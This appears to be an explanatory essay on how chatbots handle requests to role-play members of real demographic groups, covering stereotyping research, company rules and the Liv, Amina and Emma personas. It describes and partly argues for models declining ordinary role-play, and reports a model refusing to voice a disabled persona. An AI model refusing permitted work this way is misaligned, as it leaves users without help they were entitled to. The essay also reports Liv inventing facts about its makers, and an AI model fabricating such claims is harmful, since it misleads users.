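# How AI models should handle requests to role-play members of real demographic groups

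## What a request to play a member of a group asks of a model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can role-play members of real demographic groups. The model speaks in the first person as an invented character, such as a Black woman, a Mexican immigrant, a nonbinary teenager or an 80-year-old. The group may be defined by ethnicity, religion, gender, age or disability. The user usually names the group in a few words and leaves the model to invent the rest of the character. Audits have found that models often use stereotypes to do this, and people disagree about what models should do instead, if anything.

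Suppose a user types, "Play my new neighbour, a Middle Eastern man, and chat with me about your weekend." The request isn't hostile, and weekends have no special connection with the Middle East. The user may be writing a story or rehearsing a first conversation with a real neighbour, and the model cannot tell which. Either way, the request gives no other details about the man, so the model has to make up his personality and his weekend.

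### The kinds of request

Much role-play is fiction and games. On Character.AI, a platform where people build and share chatbot characters, most characters are romantic or sexual, or leave room for it. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) found that only 5% of a sample of popular character descriptions were non-intimate. Many of the non-intimate characters are relatives, and one "happy awkward family" had drawn more than 35 million interactions. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) also identifies character role-play as a distinct topic in the companion chats it analyses. In one chat, the user plays a stern parent and the chatbot a rebellious child. Such characters need not be defined by a group, but every character has some age, sex and origin, and sometimes the user specifies nothing else.

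Other users want practice. A language learner wants to chat with a pensioner in Naples, or a new manager wants to rehearse a job interview. One Character.AI user described replaying situations that had previously set off mental health episodes. Professionals also practice with simulated patients and clients. A student nurse might take a history from an invented 80-year-old, and the patient's age or disability may be part of the lesson.

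Researchers use models as stand-ins for survey respondents through persona prompting, which means instructing a model to answer as a described person. The template in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) begins "Please answer all questions as if you are", followed by a description such as "a person born and raised in a Middle Eastern country". The same scheme defines "old people" as those over 45. Much of the technique's appeal is that it costs little, but *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) cautions that a model can sound human without representing a group faithfully.

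Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, sorted the reasons researchers might have for naming an identity in a prompt:

- The answer depends on having the identity ("What is it like to be a woman in American society today?").
- The identity bears on the answer without settling it, as with opinions on immigration.
- The task is a subjective judgement, such as whether a message is offensive.
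- The researcher wants a wider spread of answers, for instance when testing a product idea.

The neighbour's weekend fits none of these well. The user has mentioned where the man comes from, but it is unclear how much that should affect what he did on Saturday.

Requests for accents and voices are narrower, since they concern sound. Examples in the April 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's guide to how its models should behave, include an explanation of cloud computing in a Mexican accent and a question in an old lady's voice (OpenAI, 2025). (The document has since been revised, most recently in August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).) A model can get such a request wrong by changing what it says as well as how it sounds.

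Some users want mockery, with an exaggerated accent, because they find the group funny. These requests are difficult to cover with any rule, because the opening message can be identical to one from a novelist or a language learner.

Requests to impersonate a named person are similar but raise different problems. *From Persona to Personalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of role-playing systems, separates demographic personas from established characters and from profiles built from one individual's data. A model playing Socrates or Hermione Granger has a record to be faithful to, in biographies, novels or films. An invented member of a group has no such record, so the only real thing the portrayal can get wrong is the group. The categories overlap. As Chen and colleagues point out, Socrates is also an ancient Greek philosopher, and a model playing him will draw on what it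 associates with ancient Greek philosophers.

The other is a plain request for hateful text, such as a list of racist jokes, another of OpenAI's examples. The user wants the contempt itself and needs no character to express it. The two kinds of request are harder to tell apart when a user invents a character to voice that contempt.

### How a few words become a character

A language model predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes this as a conditional probability, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). Given the tokens so far, w₁ to wₙ, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, as if the text came from the same body of human writing as its training data. The software picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the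 text and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

In the neighbour example, the text so far consists of the developer's hidden instructions and the user's sentence. If the sentence had said only "a man", the likely continuations would be whatever tends to follow that phrase in novels, interviews and forum posts. Adding "Middle Eastern" makes words that often appear near "Middle Eastern" in that writing more likely. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) found this shift in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which have long been superseded. They had the models describe invented people from various groups, then looked for "marked words", which appeared significantly more often in one group's descriptions than in those of a reference group. With white personas as the reference, the marked words for Middle Eastern personas included "religious", "traditional", "headscarf" and "beard".

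If the model's first reply has the neighbour driving his mother to Friday prayers, everything after it has to fit that detail. He now has a religion, a mother nearby and probably a car, none of which the user mentioned. Shanahan and colleagues compare this with a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot is supposed to be thinking of an object but hasn't picked one. It gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, and if the user regenerates the final reveal, it sometimes names a different object. They liken the model to an improvising actor rather than one who has studied a part. Similarly, the model has not settled on a particular neighbour when it writes its first reply, and each line narrows the range of neighbours it could go on to play.

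Commercial chatbots go through further training after learning to predict text. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a chatbot still simulates characters after this stage. They say a model first learns to simulate many characters, and developers then refine one of them, the helpful "Assistant" whom users normally meet. A model asked to play the neighbour would then be simulating the Assistant playing him, and some of the Assistant's politeness may well carry over to him. Marks and colleagues work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and say they are unsure how complete the account is.

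A request to play "a Middle Eastern man" leaves most of the character unspecified. As a rough measure, a prompt for generating realistic user profiles in *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) asks for fifteen attributes, including name, age, gender, job, what the person eats and watches, whom they live with, whether they keep a pet, and a single quirk. The phrase specifies only gender, since the list has no entry for regional origin. It could describe a Coptic pharmacist from Cairo, a Turkish bus driver, an Iranian Jewish student or a man born in Leeds to Iraqi parents. A chat about the weekend draws on perhaps half of the fifteen attributes, so the model has to fill them in almost at once, and it will most likely use whatever its training text most associates with the phrase.

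Small changes in wording alter the result. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, reviewed prompts from 47 papers and found three common ways of assigning the role: direct ("You are a Hispanic woman"), third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman") and a mock interview in which the character states her own background. They also found three ways of signalling the group: a descriptive label, a form-like category ("a person of gender 'female'") and a name such as Ms. Garcia. They hypothesize that explicit labels call up text about the group as a group more directly than names do.

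The wording a user chooses to disclose their own identity can also change a model's answer. In an example from *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026), Gemma-3-27B answered "yes" to a question when it had no information about the user. When the prompt stated the user's gender as "I am …", the model no longer answered "yes" for women, men or nonbinary people. When the prompt used "The user is …", it answered "yes" only for nonbinary people. This is a single question, but it shows that a prompt doesn't simply retrieve one fixed picture of a nonbinary person from the model.

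### What can go wrong with the character

A stereotype is a generalisation about the members of a social category, for example that Middle Eastern men are devout. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) takes this broad definition from psychology. *Marked Personas* uses a narrower one, counting only traits whose association with a group reinforces existing social hierarchies. The broad definition is easier to apply, because one can recognise a stereotype in a reply before deciding what harm it does.

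On the broad definition, a stereotype can be positive. A neighbour who insists that you come in and eat is likeable, but he is as much a product of the label as a sinister neighbour would be. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng and colleagues found that the words distinguishing each group were mostly positive in tone, but they still saw reasons to worry. Portrayals of Black women emphasised "strength" and "resilience", and they cite research linking the ideal of the Strong Black Woman to psychological distress, poor health and suicidal behaviour. That research concerns women who live with the ideal, so applying it to chatbot characters takes an extra inference. Expecting people to be resilient, they add, also makes the conditions that demand resilience look normal. Their point about conversation applies to chatbot characters without the extra inference, since a model that describes only its female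 characters as "independent" implies that independence in a woman is worth remarking on.

A caricature exaggerates a group's distinctive traits so much that they displace a response to the topic. When Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4 speak as a nonbinary person about computers and electronics, the replies in their example focused on identity and LGBTQ+ activism. The same prompt with just "a person" produced replies about computers. Group membership can reasonably show in an answer, and on some topics it should. A model playing a Muslim neighbour could mention Eid when talking about a weekend that included it, but the portrayal becomes a caricature if the neighbour can talk only about prayer, spices and the old country.

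Misportrayal means speaking for a group as outsiders imagine it rather than as its members would speak. In an example from Wang and colleagues, GPT-4 answers a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision and mentions being unable to fully see images of crowds at the border. They trace the problem to the training text. People seldom state their own demographic group when they write, so a phrase like "a person with impaired vision" often comes from an outsider describing such people.

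Flattening means making the members of a group more alike than they are. When asked what it is like to be nonbinary, the models in the same study often made the same complaint, that people ignored their pronouns, while one human respondent explained that he/him and they/them were both fine. Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to the training objective, which rewards a model for producing the likelier text. This explanation is incomplete, because a model that matched its training text perfectly would reproduce the full variety of that text if sampled without adjustment. Some of the sameness must therefore come from imperfect learning or later tuning, and Wang and colleagues do suspect tuning in the GPT models. But even a perfect match would reproduce only the variety in what people have written about a group, which can be much smaller than the variety among its members.

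To measure any of this, researchers usually compare a model's portrayals with its default persona, the character it produces when told only "a person". This baseline is not neutral. *CoMPosT* cites earlier findings that models default to Western, white and masculine perspectives, and that English text often treats "person" as if it meant "man". When "Middle Eastern" is removed from the neighbour request, the man who appears is just back from the hardware store and planning a barbecue. He has a background too, though many readers would not notice it.

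### Four possible responses

A model can respond to the neighbour request by answering straight away as the man and letting the user direct the conversation from there.

A model can decline to speak as an invented member of the group. In *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), the model HER-32B sometimes did this when asked to introduce itself as someone with an intellectual disability.

The model can play the group member and add a caveat before, during or after the conversation that the portrayal is invented or may not be typical.

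The model can instead play a particular individual, such as Karim, a radiographer who works night shifts and spent most of Saturday returning a sofa. His family comes from Basra, which is one fact about him among many.

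## The case for playing the character as asked

One argument for playing the character as asked comes from fiction, because a writer can hardly write a novel if she may not imagine people unlike herself. The novelist Lionel Shriver made this argument at the Brisbane Writers Festival (*Shriver's hot button speech on cultural appropriation*, 2016). She was criticising the idea of cultural appropriation, which the law professor Susan Scafidi defines as using another culture's expressions or artefacts without permission. Shriver asked how a novelist would get permission to write an Indonesian character, and whether she would have to collect signatures on a street corner. If writers may draw only on their own experience, she said, they can write only memoir. We would lose the chapters of Matthew Kneale's *English Passengers* that have an Aboriginal narrator, and all of *Johnny Got His Gun*, in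 which Dalton Trumbo, who was not disabled, wrote as a soldier with no arms, legs or face.

She also said the criticism had changed her own work. As a young novelist she wrote Black characters and Black dialect without hesitating. By 2016 she was careful to give a Mexican American character standard English and no accent, and she said she would be very reluctant to write a whole novel from the perspective of someone of another race. One reviewer had complained that her latest book, *The Mandibles*, was about a straight, white America. Another had called it racist, citing a scene in which the family keeps a Black woman with dementia on a leash. She said the natural result was that she would leave Black characters out next time.

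This part of the speech applies best to chatbots. If a model refuses to play "a Middle Eastern man" but readily plays "a man", its users get stories full of the default persona that leave everyone else out.

Yassmin Abdel-Magied, an engineer and writer, walked out of the speech, and festival officials publicly renounced it, Time reported. Overland's *Let's talk about the elephant in the room* describes Abdel-Magied as objecting to Shriver's self-appointed right to take other people's stories and exploit them for her own purposes, and finds valid points on both sides. Shriver had already answered part of this objection in the speech, where she said that of course authors exploit their characters, since authors make them up.

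Abdel-Magied's own essay also argued that a white man can publish a novel about a Nigerian woman when the Nigerian woman cannot get published. This argument about access is harder to dismiss, but it concerns the scarce places on publishers' lists. A private chat about the weekend takes nobody's place, though a user who publishes the result may.

### Practice and research

Medical schools have used actors as patients since the 1960s, and the actors don't need to have the disease they portray. Role-play with a model extends this practice to people who cannot hire an actor. A student nurse can practise at any hour and start again after a mistake. A trainee social worker can practise interviewing a recent immigrant before meeting one whose housing depends on the outcome. If the model refused to play any patient or client with a stated age, disability or ethnicity, students would practise only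 with its default persona and would have to learn to work with everyone else on the job.

The comparison with actors also shows a weakness in this argument. An actor playing a patient works from a written case with symptoms, a medical history and a reason for coming in, but a student who types "an 80-year-old woman" has supplied none of these. If the model makes her deaf and muddled because its training text often portrays old women that way, the student learns to talk to old women as if they were all deaf and muddled.

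The research case rests largely on *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, could stand in for American survey respondents. The researchers turned real participants' survey answers into short first-person backstories and had the model continue them. In one test, they used backstories from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, and the model filled in how each person had voted for president in 2012, 2016 and 2020. Its answers correlated with people's reported votes at 0.9 or higher in each year. Argyle and colleagues called this property "algorithmic fidelity", meaning that the model had learned how attitudes go together within many different groups, not just one average opinion. If they are right, a request to answer as a member of a group draws on real information about that group, which the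 user doesn't get if the model declines.

The backstories, however, gave party, ideology, churchgoing, interest in politics and home state as well as race, gender and age. Anyone who knows that a man is a conservative Republican can guess how he voted in 2012, and the model did much worse with people who leaned towards neither party. The misportrayal and flattening that Wang and colleagues found came from prompts that named an identity and little else, which is closer to what the user in the neighbour example typed. Matching a group's votes is also a different task from portraying one member's everyday life believably. So *Out of One, Many* supports playing group members when the user or researcher has supplied a fair amount of detail about them, but gives much less support to improvising from a label.

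### Who should choose the characters

Either users decide which characters a model will play in their own conversations, or a handful of companies decide for everyone. If a company stops its model from playing Middle Eastern neighbours, to spare people an insulting portrayal, the model will also refuse to play them for a Lebanese novelist writing about her father.

OpenAI's published position is close to this. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues against concentrating AI's benefits or control among a few. The *Model Spec* (October 2025 edition) tells OpenAI's models to assume good intentions and to refuse a request only when a rule requires it. It bases this on "intellectual freedom", and warns against avoiding topics in ways that, repeated at scale, could exclude some viewpoints from public life. Even when a request might be illicit, the model should not question users about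 their motives to decide whether to help. A model following these rules would not ask the user in the neighbour example whether they were a novelist or a bigot.

OpenAI's rules tell the model to comply with role-play requests without imposing an objective point of view. In one example, a developer has told the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action. OpenAI wants a plain "No" with reasons, and counts breaking character to offer both sides as a violation. Inventing a character's life doesn't count as lying, because a reasonable user doesn't expect role-play to be true. Under these rules, declining to play the neighbour would be a false refusal, meaning the model turns down something its own rules allow.

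OpenAI's notes on its December 2025 and August 2026 revisions list no change to these rules, though both sets of notes mention unspecified small edits. But since the December revision, the model should refuse sexualised or violent immersive role-play with users aged 13 to 17.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, also leans towards playing the character but leaves more to judgement. It compares Claude to a good actor, who can take on many voices while keeping the same values and who makes ethical choices about which parts to play. Its examples of excessive caution include refusing to engage with fiction and assuming bad intent on thin evidence. When a request could do harm, Anthropic wants Claude to weigh creative expression and fairness, among other values, but it gives no formula for trading one against the other.

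One exercise in the constitution is for Claude to imagine the whole range of people who might plausibly send a given message, then pick the response that would work best as a policy for all of them. The people asking Claude to play the neighbour probably include writers, language learners, people with a new neighbour and people who are bored. A few will want someone to laugh at, but an ordinary chat about the weekend gives them little to laugh at. That favours playing him. But the same reasoning also complicates the case for playing him, because a stock character who would be a minor lapse in one conversation would be repeated for everyone who asks.

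### Where the freedom ends

People who want users to choose can still rule out contempt for a group. OpenAI puts its ban on hateful content at the "root" level of its rules, so neither developers nor users can override it. The ban covers slurs, insults and any language that demeans or dehumanises people for traits such as race, religion, gender, sexual orientation or disability. In OpenAI's examples, one user has run out of ways to taunt a boy at school for being gay, and another wants a list of reasons to put Christians in camps. The model should decline both requests and offer something else.

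Other examples show that rudeness alone is not the problem. The model should roast a short, balding computer science professor who asks for it. It should include "no parents" in a flatshare advertisement, but leave out "no white people". By the same reasoning, the neighbour can be as rude about the user's lawn as the user likes, but the model should not use him to jeer at Muslims.

OpenAI allows depictions of hateful content in critical, analytical or educational contexts but does not list fiction among them, so the limits are harder to identify in a story. A novelist who asks the model to play a neighbour describing a slur someone shouted at him has a decent claim to the exception, but the claim is less certain if the model is asked to play the man who shouted it.

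There are limits on how a user can use a character. OpenAI bars messages designed to manipulate the political views of a particular demographic group, and its examples include a letter meant to persuade 32-year-old Black men to support abortion bans. A user may ask the model to play such a man and talk politics with him, but the model should not write the letter if the user then asks for it. Sexual content about a minor is not allowed even in fiction, which matters for any request to play a teenager.

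Meta's written rules were looser. In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on a leaked internal document, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, which Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved. It prohibited hate speech but, as an exception, allowed statements demeaning people on the basis of protected characteristics. Meta's chatbot could therefore write a paragraph arguing that Black people are dumber than white people. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, and its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company was revising it. He said Meta had removed passages allowing romantic conversations with children, which he called erroneous. Other passages that Reuters had raised had not yet been revised.

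The case for role-play doesn't require a model to write a paragraph calling Black people stupid. Shriver was defending the attempt to imagine another person, and writing that paragraph doesn't involve imagining anyone.

### How much the user actually asked for

A model that plays the neighbour as asked starts in character. He says hello over the fence, mentions that he is worn out from grilling lamb for fourteen people when his cousins came on Saturday, and asks what the user got up to. If the user went hiking, he asks where. If the user wants him to be a grumpy widower, the model plays him that way from the next reply.

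The user asked only for a "Middle Eastern man", and the model added the stereotypical cousins and lamb. Describing this as playing the character "as asked" wrongly attributes the model's choices to the user.

A novelist is in a different position. Shriver made the narrator of *We Need to Talk About Kevin* Armenian, and when an Armenian American wrote to object, she could explain that her best friend in the United States was Armenian and that she thought something "dark and aggrieved" in the culture of the diaspora suited the book. A reader may well dislike the second reason, which is itself a generalisation about a people, but Shriver made the decision herself and answered for it.

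Shriver also didn't think that a group label is enough to make a character. Being Armenian is "only by way of a start", she said, and she had recently given a bad review to a well-meaning novel about Chinese immigrants because being Chinese was nearly all there was to its characters. She would probably have criticised the neighbour for the same reason.

Defenders of playing the character as asked can reply that the user is free to correct the portrayal. Someone reading a novel can't change its Armenian character, but a user who is tired of hearing about lamb can say so, and the model can make the character a vegetarian in its next message. OpenAI recommends much the same approach to ambiguous requests in general. If a user asks about colleges in Rochester, the model should assume they mean the city in New York, answer, and invite a correction, because frequent small questions waste people's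 time.

How well this works depends on what the user already knows. Someone who meant Rochester, Minnesota, or a novelist with a particular man in mind will notice the mistake at once. Someone rehearsing a first conversation with a real neighbour may not, because they have no picture of him to compare with the model's. If they already expected lamb and cousins, the reply will look right to them. Members of the group are often the users best able to spot the stereotype, and leaving them to correct it seems a poor arrangement.

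OpenAI also treats some requests as too vague to fill in by guessing. When a user wants help with a Valentine's card for her husband, the model should first ask what he is like, because a generic card wouldn't help her. A request to play a neighbour described in three words is somewhat similar, although most people would find it odd to answer a questionnaire before chatting about the weekend.

A better answer for this side is to concede the point about the lamb. OpenAI's guideline on creativity says models should go beyond the obvious, and it rates "homes in vegas" poorly as a name for a podcast about Las Vegas property because the name is a cliché. The lamb-grilling neighbour fails for the same reason, whether or not the portrayal is harmful. OpenAI's rule on accents goes further and tells models to avoid stereotypes altogether. A defender of user freedom can accept all this and still hold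 that the user should get a neighbour straight away, without having to explain why they want one.

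## The case for declining

People who think the model should decline object to it speaking as a member of a real demographic group, however well it does so. When a man says "security stopped me at the airport again", listeners give the remark weight because they assume it happened to him. A model can write the same sentence without having had the experience, and a user who wants to learn about such lives may believe the invented remark as readily as a real one.

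Philosophers debated this long before chatbots. Linda Alcoff (1991), in *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, asked whether anyone can validly speak for others, especially for people unlike them or less privileged. One of her examples was Anne Cameron, a white Canadian novelist who wrote first-person accounts of the lives of Native Canadian women. At a feminist book fair in Montreal in 1988, a group of Native writers, who found her books disempowering for Native authors, asked her to "move over", and she agreed.

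Alcoff disagreed with feminists who had concluded that people should speak only for themselves. She thought this could be a way of avoiding responsibility, since keeping quiet about an injustice to someone else is also a choice. She wanted people to examine why they wish to speak for others, how their own position affects what they say, whether they will answer for it, and what effect it will have.

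A chatbot is hard to hold accountable for what it says. When Shriver made a narrator Armenian, an Armenian American could write to her and complain. If a model misrepresents a Middle Eastern neighbour in a private chat, probably no Middle Eastern man is there to hear it, and the character is gone when the user closes the window.

### Replacing people who could have been asked

A simulated person can also take the place of a real one. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed thirteen papers and three commercial products that explored using models instead of human participants in research and product development. Fourteen of the sixteen mentioned speed or scale, and eight mentioned cost. Eight also suggested that models could make data more diverse by simulating the women, ethnic minorities or "vulnerable populations" that a study lacked. *Six Fallacies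 in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) mentions a company that advertises user research "without the users", and argues that models can complement participants but not replace them.

Agnew and colleagues distinguish faults that better technology might fix from those it would not. Models make things up, keep the attitudes of the period they were trained on, and are poor at minority opinions, all of which could improve. But they also think that participation should give people representation, meaning that the project responds to their needs and interests, and inclusion, meaning that they have some power over it. A woman taking part in a study can refuse a question, withdraw her data or complain to a newspaper. If a model answers in her place, she loses those powers to the developers.

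Their third value is understanding. They imagine an alien wandering into a laboratory at night and nudging the mouse, so that the computer records a preference between two website designs. The researcher shouldn't count it, because she can't assume that in the same seat she would experience roughly what the alien does. She can assume this about a human participant, which lets her interpret a click as a preference.

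This part of the case applies even when the model avoids stereotypes. If anything, it gets stronger as models improve, because the better a simulated refugee matches the surveys, the more tempting it becomes to stop surveying refugees. It is much weaker for the simulated neighbour, because a user who rehearses a conversation with him will probably go on to have the real one, and might not have dared to without the rehearsal.

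### Blackface and tourism

In the minstrel shows of nineteenth-century America, white performers blackened their faces with burnt cork and played Black people as objects of ridicule. The term "digital blackface" compares some uses of digital media to those performances. Joshua Lumpkin Green used it in a 2006 master's thesis about Black men in video games, and Lauren Michele Jackson brought it to a much larger audience in 2017 with a Teen Vogue essay about white people's fondness for reaction GIFs of Black people. Both object that people who aren't Black can adopt a Black persona for entertainment and drop it when they like.

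Lisa Nakamura used the term "identity tourism" in a 1995 essay about LambdaMOO, a text-only virtual world where players typed descriptions of their own characters. Players who chose Asian characters often made them samurai or geishas. Nakamura called these players tourists because they could try out a race for an evening without any of the risks of belonging to it.

In the neighbour example, the model plays the character and the user doesn't pretend to be anyone. The comparison with tourism still works, perhaps better than before, because the user is like a visitor watching someone perform local colour on request. It's less clear who is responsible for the blackface, though in the best-known public cases critics blamed the organisation that built the character.

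### Liv, Amina and Emma

Meta released 28 AI personas on Facebook and Instagram in 2023, according to Ammon News' *Meta is killing off its own AI-powered Instagram and Facebook profiles*. One was Liv, a "proud Black queer momma of 2 & truth-teller", whose profile was labeled as managed by Meta. In January 2025 the Washington Post columnist Karen Attiah asked Liv how it celebrated its African American heritage. Liv mentioned Juneteenth, Kwanzaa and its mom's famous fried chicken and collard greens, according to the excerpt from Attiah's column in Althouse's *I talked to Meta's Black AI character* (2025).

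Attiah also asked who had made Liv. According to Fortune (2025), Liv replied that its creators were ten white men, one white woman and one Asian man, and called the lack of Black creators a "pretty glaring omission given my identity". GZERO Media wrote that Liv had "disclosed" this. But unless Meta had put a staff list in the character's instructions, the model had no source for this, and would have generated the twelve creators the same way it generated the fried chicken. Attiah was more careful, saying in an NPR interview carried by KRCU Public Radio (2025) that she didn't take Liv's claims at face value.

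The fried chicken is better evidence against Meta than the confession, because it shows what the company was offering its users. Meta removed the accounts within hours of their going viral. It said the reason was a bug that had stopped people from blocking them. *Off Script* (Taylor, 2026), a comic about the affair, reproduces this explanation. When NPR's Ayesha Rascoe asked whether humanlike personas should at least be diverse, Attiah said she would prefer humans.

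*Does the United Nations need agents?* (Albrecht, 2025) describes Amina, a simulated refugee from the Metche camp in Chad that Albrecht and his team built at the United Nations University's Centre for Policy Research. Amina was meant to answer aid workers' questions when a survey would be too slow or too dangerous. A separate AI system collected material for its answers, including surveys, reports, folklore, religious texts and posts from diaspora forums. Amina matched real refugees' answers on 16 of 20 questions from surveys outside that material. 404 Media's *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees* shows Amina as a woman in a blue blazer, who told the reporter that she was "hanging in there, yeah".

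In May 2025 the centre showed Amina to humanitarian workers, mediators and development experts at a workshop. One asked why anyone would present refugees as AI creations when millions of real ones can tell their own stories, and Albrecht (2025), in *The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action*, reports that others felt the same. Some feared that Amina would make real suffering look milder than it is. They did see a use in letting aid workers test their own prejudices on a persona before meeting any refugees. (Some of the participants may have been refugees themselves. The rest were also speaking for others.)

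Albrecht defends Amina by arguing that where fighting or an epidemic rules out a survey, the alternative may be no data at all, and some data may be better than none. This is a serious defence, but a wrong answer from Amina could also send aid to the wrong place. He accepts much of the criticism and recommends giving refugee-led organisations from Darfur the power to approve or change such a persona, not just a chance to comment. The people he thanks for helping to build his two personas include an art director, a former Doctors Without Borders worker and students from three New York institutions.

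Albrecht's *AI agents in global governance* (2025) presents simulated people as a remedy for a "perspective deficit", the absence of vulnerable groups from policy forums. Agnew and colleagues would disagree, because they think simulating people because they have been left out devalues them further without including them.

On 9 November 2026, the Seattle company Nuance Labs released Emma, a video avatar that reacts while the user is still talking. Skinner's *She Licensed Her Face to Nuance Labs. Then AI Emma Went Viral* reports that Emma has the face and voice of Courtney Goffney, an actress and dancer who auditioned for the job and licensed her likeness. Nuance Labs' *Meet Emma, the First Nuplex Persona* (2026) says that Emma's mannerisms belong to a specific character, not an average of the training data, and that Emma never claims to be human.

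Nuance Labs had avoided several things critics disliked about Liv, but within about a week Hill (2026) reported the same charge in *Critics Call Nuance Labs' AI Avatar 'Emma' Digital Blackface*. Courquet-Lesaulnier (2026), in *Emma AI Is Creepy as Hell. People Keep Talking to it Anyway*, compares Emma to the mammy, the stock figure of a Black woman who soothes everyone and to whom people can say anything. She also quotes the critic Rebecca Carroll: "It's an AI problem. Leave us out of it."

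Jalloh (2026), in *Emma AI and Digital Blackface*, accepts that the actress, Goffney, agreed and was paid, and asks who took part in the company's decision that the face should be Black. It's a fair question, but it is hard to say what answer would be enough. Goffney can license her own face, but neither she nor any number of Black employees can consent on behalf of Black women.

Goffney told Newsweek that she finds people's exchanges with Emma hilarious and likes how it pushes back against rude remarks. She had also asked for limits on what it could say about politics, race and religion, because she wanted Emma's identity to be separate from her own. In a TikTok video that Courquet-Lesaulnier quotes, she said that Emma is clearly Black, but "she is not going to talk about that with you". Liv described its heritage when asked and Emma avoids the subject, but critics accused the makers of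 both of blackface. Adjusting how much a character talks about race will probably not satisfy them.

### What carries over to a user's request

In the neighbour example, the user chooses the character's identity, whereas Meta, the United Nations University and Nuance Labs each chose one themselves, gave it a name and presented it to the public. The answer to Jalloh's question is therefore that the user asked for a Middle Eastern man, perhaps because one has moved in next door. The worry about posing as a real person mostly doesn't apply either, because the user knows that the neighbour doesn't exist, while Liv's profile appeared among those of real people. Nor will any agency use the neighbour's account of his Saturday to decide how to distribute food.

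The objection to the content carries over. Liv's fried chicken and the neighbour's grilled lamb have the same origin, and neither group had any say in how it was portrayed. The worry about the mammy stereotype also carries over, because a user who wants a Black woman to order about can get one from a text chatbot as easily as from Emma, and fewer people will see it happen.

The same displacement occurs when the user publishes or sells the result. In *TikTok And Instagram Nix AI-Influencers That Cosplay Black Women*, Hill (June 2026) reported that the two platforms were acting against AI-generated influencers that appeared to use Black women's content without consent. A model that will play a Black woman for anyone could write captions for such influencers.

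### Ways of declining

A model can decline the first-person voice and still help. If asked to play the neighbour, it could say that it would rather not speak as a Middle Eastern man but can talk about how he might have spent his weekend. It might explain that some people from the region go to the mosque on Friday, others go to church on Sunday, and plenty do neither and spend Saturday at a child's football match or catching up on sleep. A man who grew up in Dubai may remember weekends that fell on Friday and Saturday. The model could also suggest questions to ask the neighbour. This may be more useful than the role-play to someone about to meet a real neighbour, but it doesn't help someone who wanted a chat or a scene for a story.

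A third-person reply doesn't entirely avoid the objection to speaking for others either. Alcoff thought that speaking about people and speaking for them were hard to separate, since both involve representing them. The third-person reply also has to generalise about several hundred million people, whereas a role-played character only has to describe one person's weekend.

A model can point the user to accounts by members of the group, such as memoirs, interviews and oral histories. For someone who wants to know what life is like in the Metche camp, a refugee's own testimony, if there is any, is a better place to start than Amina. But these accounts can't replace role-play for a user who needs to practise a conversation, such as a student nurse learning to take a medical history.

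A narrower policy is to decline only for some purposes. A model could refuse to produce two hundred invented interviews for a report on what refugees need, but still write a refugee into a short story. This policy best fits the reasoning of Agnew and colleagues, whose objections concern research and development. However, the model often can't tell the purpose unless the user states it, as many researchers do.

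A model could instead decline by topic, as in Emma's restrictions, without having to guess the user's motives. A model playing the neighbour would talk about his weekend or his car, but it would step out of character and answer in the third person if the user asked what people in the Middle East think of Americans.

Refusing outright is the easiest policy to apply. It is also the furthest from Alcoff's view that silence isn't always the responsible choice. A user who asks for a Middle Eastern character may be Middle Eastern himself, and he could find it insulting that the model will play anyone except a man like him. Whether refusals do more harm than poor portrayals is an empirical question.

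### Novelists, actors and invented neighbours

Shriver's objection about novels also applies here. Defenders of declining can reply that a novelist works on a character for years, signs the book and takes responsibility for it. But Anne Cameron signed her books, and the Native writers still asked her to move over. They, like Abdel-Magied, were objecting to the effect on other authors, and a private conversation doesn't affect other authors.

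Acting isn't a clear counterexample either, since blackface was a kind of acting. Casting has also become stricter, even for voices. In 2020 *The Simpsons* stopped using white actors for non-white characters. But that decision opened the parts to other actors. No chatbot is Middle Eastern, so if a model declines to play the neighbour, nobody else takes the part.

Actors have a separate objection, based on jobs. When the synthetic performer Tilly Norwood appeared in 2025, the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA said it opposed replacing human performers with synthetic ones (Fortune, 2025). This objection applies to an avatar of any race. It has some force against using AI to simulate patients, because medical schools pay actors to play them. It doesn't apply to a casual chat with a simulated neighbor about the weekend, since nobody would have hired an actor for that.

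The model has no more experience of being a white American man than of being an Iraqi, so if lack of experience disqualifies it from playing one, it should also disqualify it from playing the other. A defender can reply that outsiders have a long history of speaking over some groups and not others, which is why Alcoff asked in particular about the less privileged. I think this reply works, but it means someone at the company has to list the groups a model may not play.

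The fictional neighbour may be taken to speak for a group even when he speaks only for himself, as when he says that his car failed its inspection. Townsend and Lupin, in *Representation and Epistemic Violence*, discuss people whom others take to be speaking for a group although they never claimed to, and who may find the role hard to escape, especially if the group is subordinated. In Stanford University's *Philosopher Wendy Salkin tackles the ethics of speaking for others*, Salkin gives the familiar example of the only Black person in a room, whom everyone treats as speaking for all Black people.

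An invented neighbour can't suffer those wrongs as a real person can, but the user can still make the same mistake of treating one man as representative of his group. The risk is greater if he is the only Middle Eastern man the user has talked to all year, and if the user specified nothing about him except his origin. A novel with five Lebanese characters who disagree with one another carries less of this risk.

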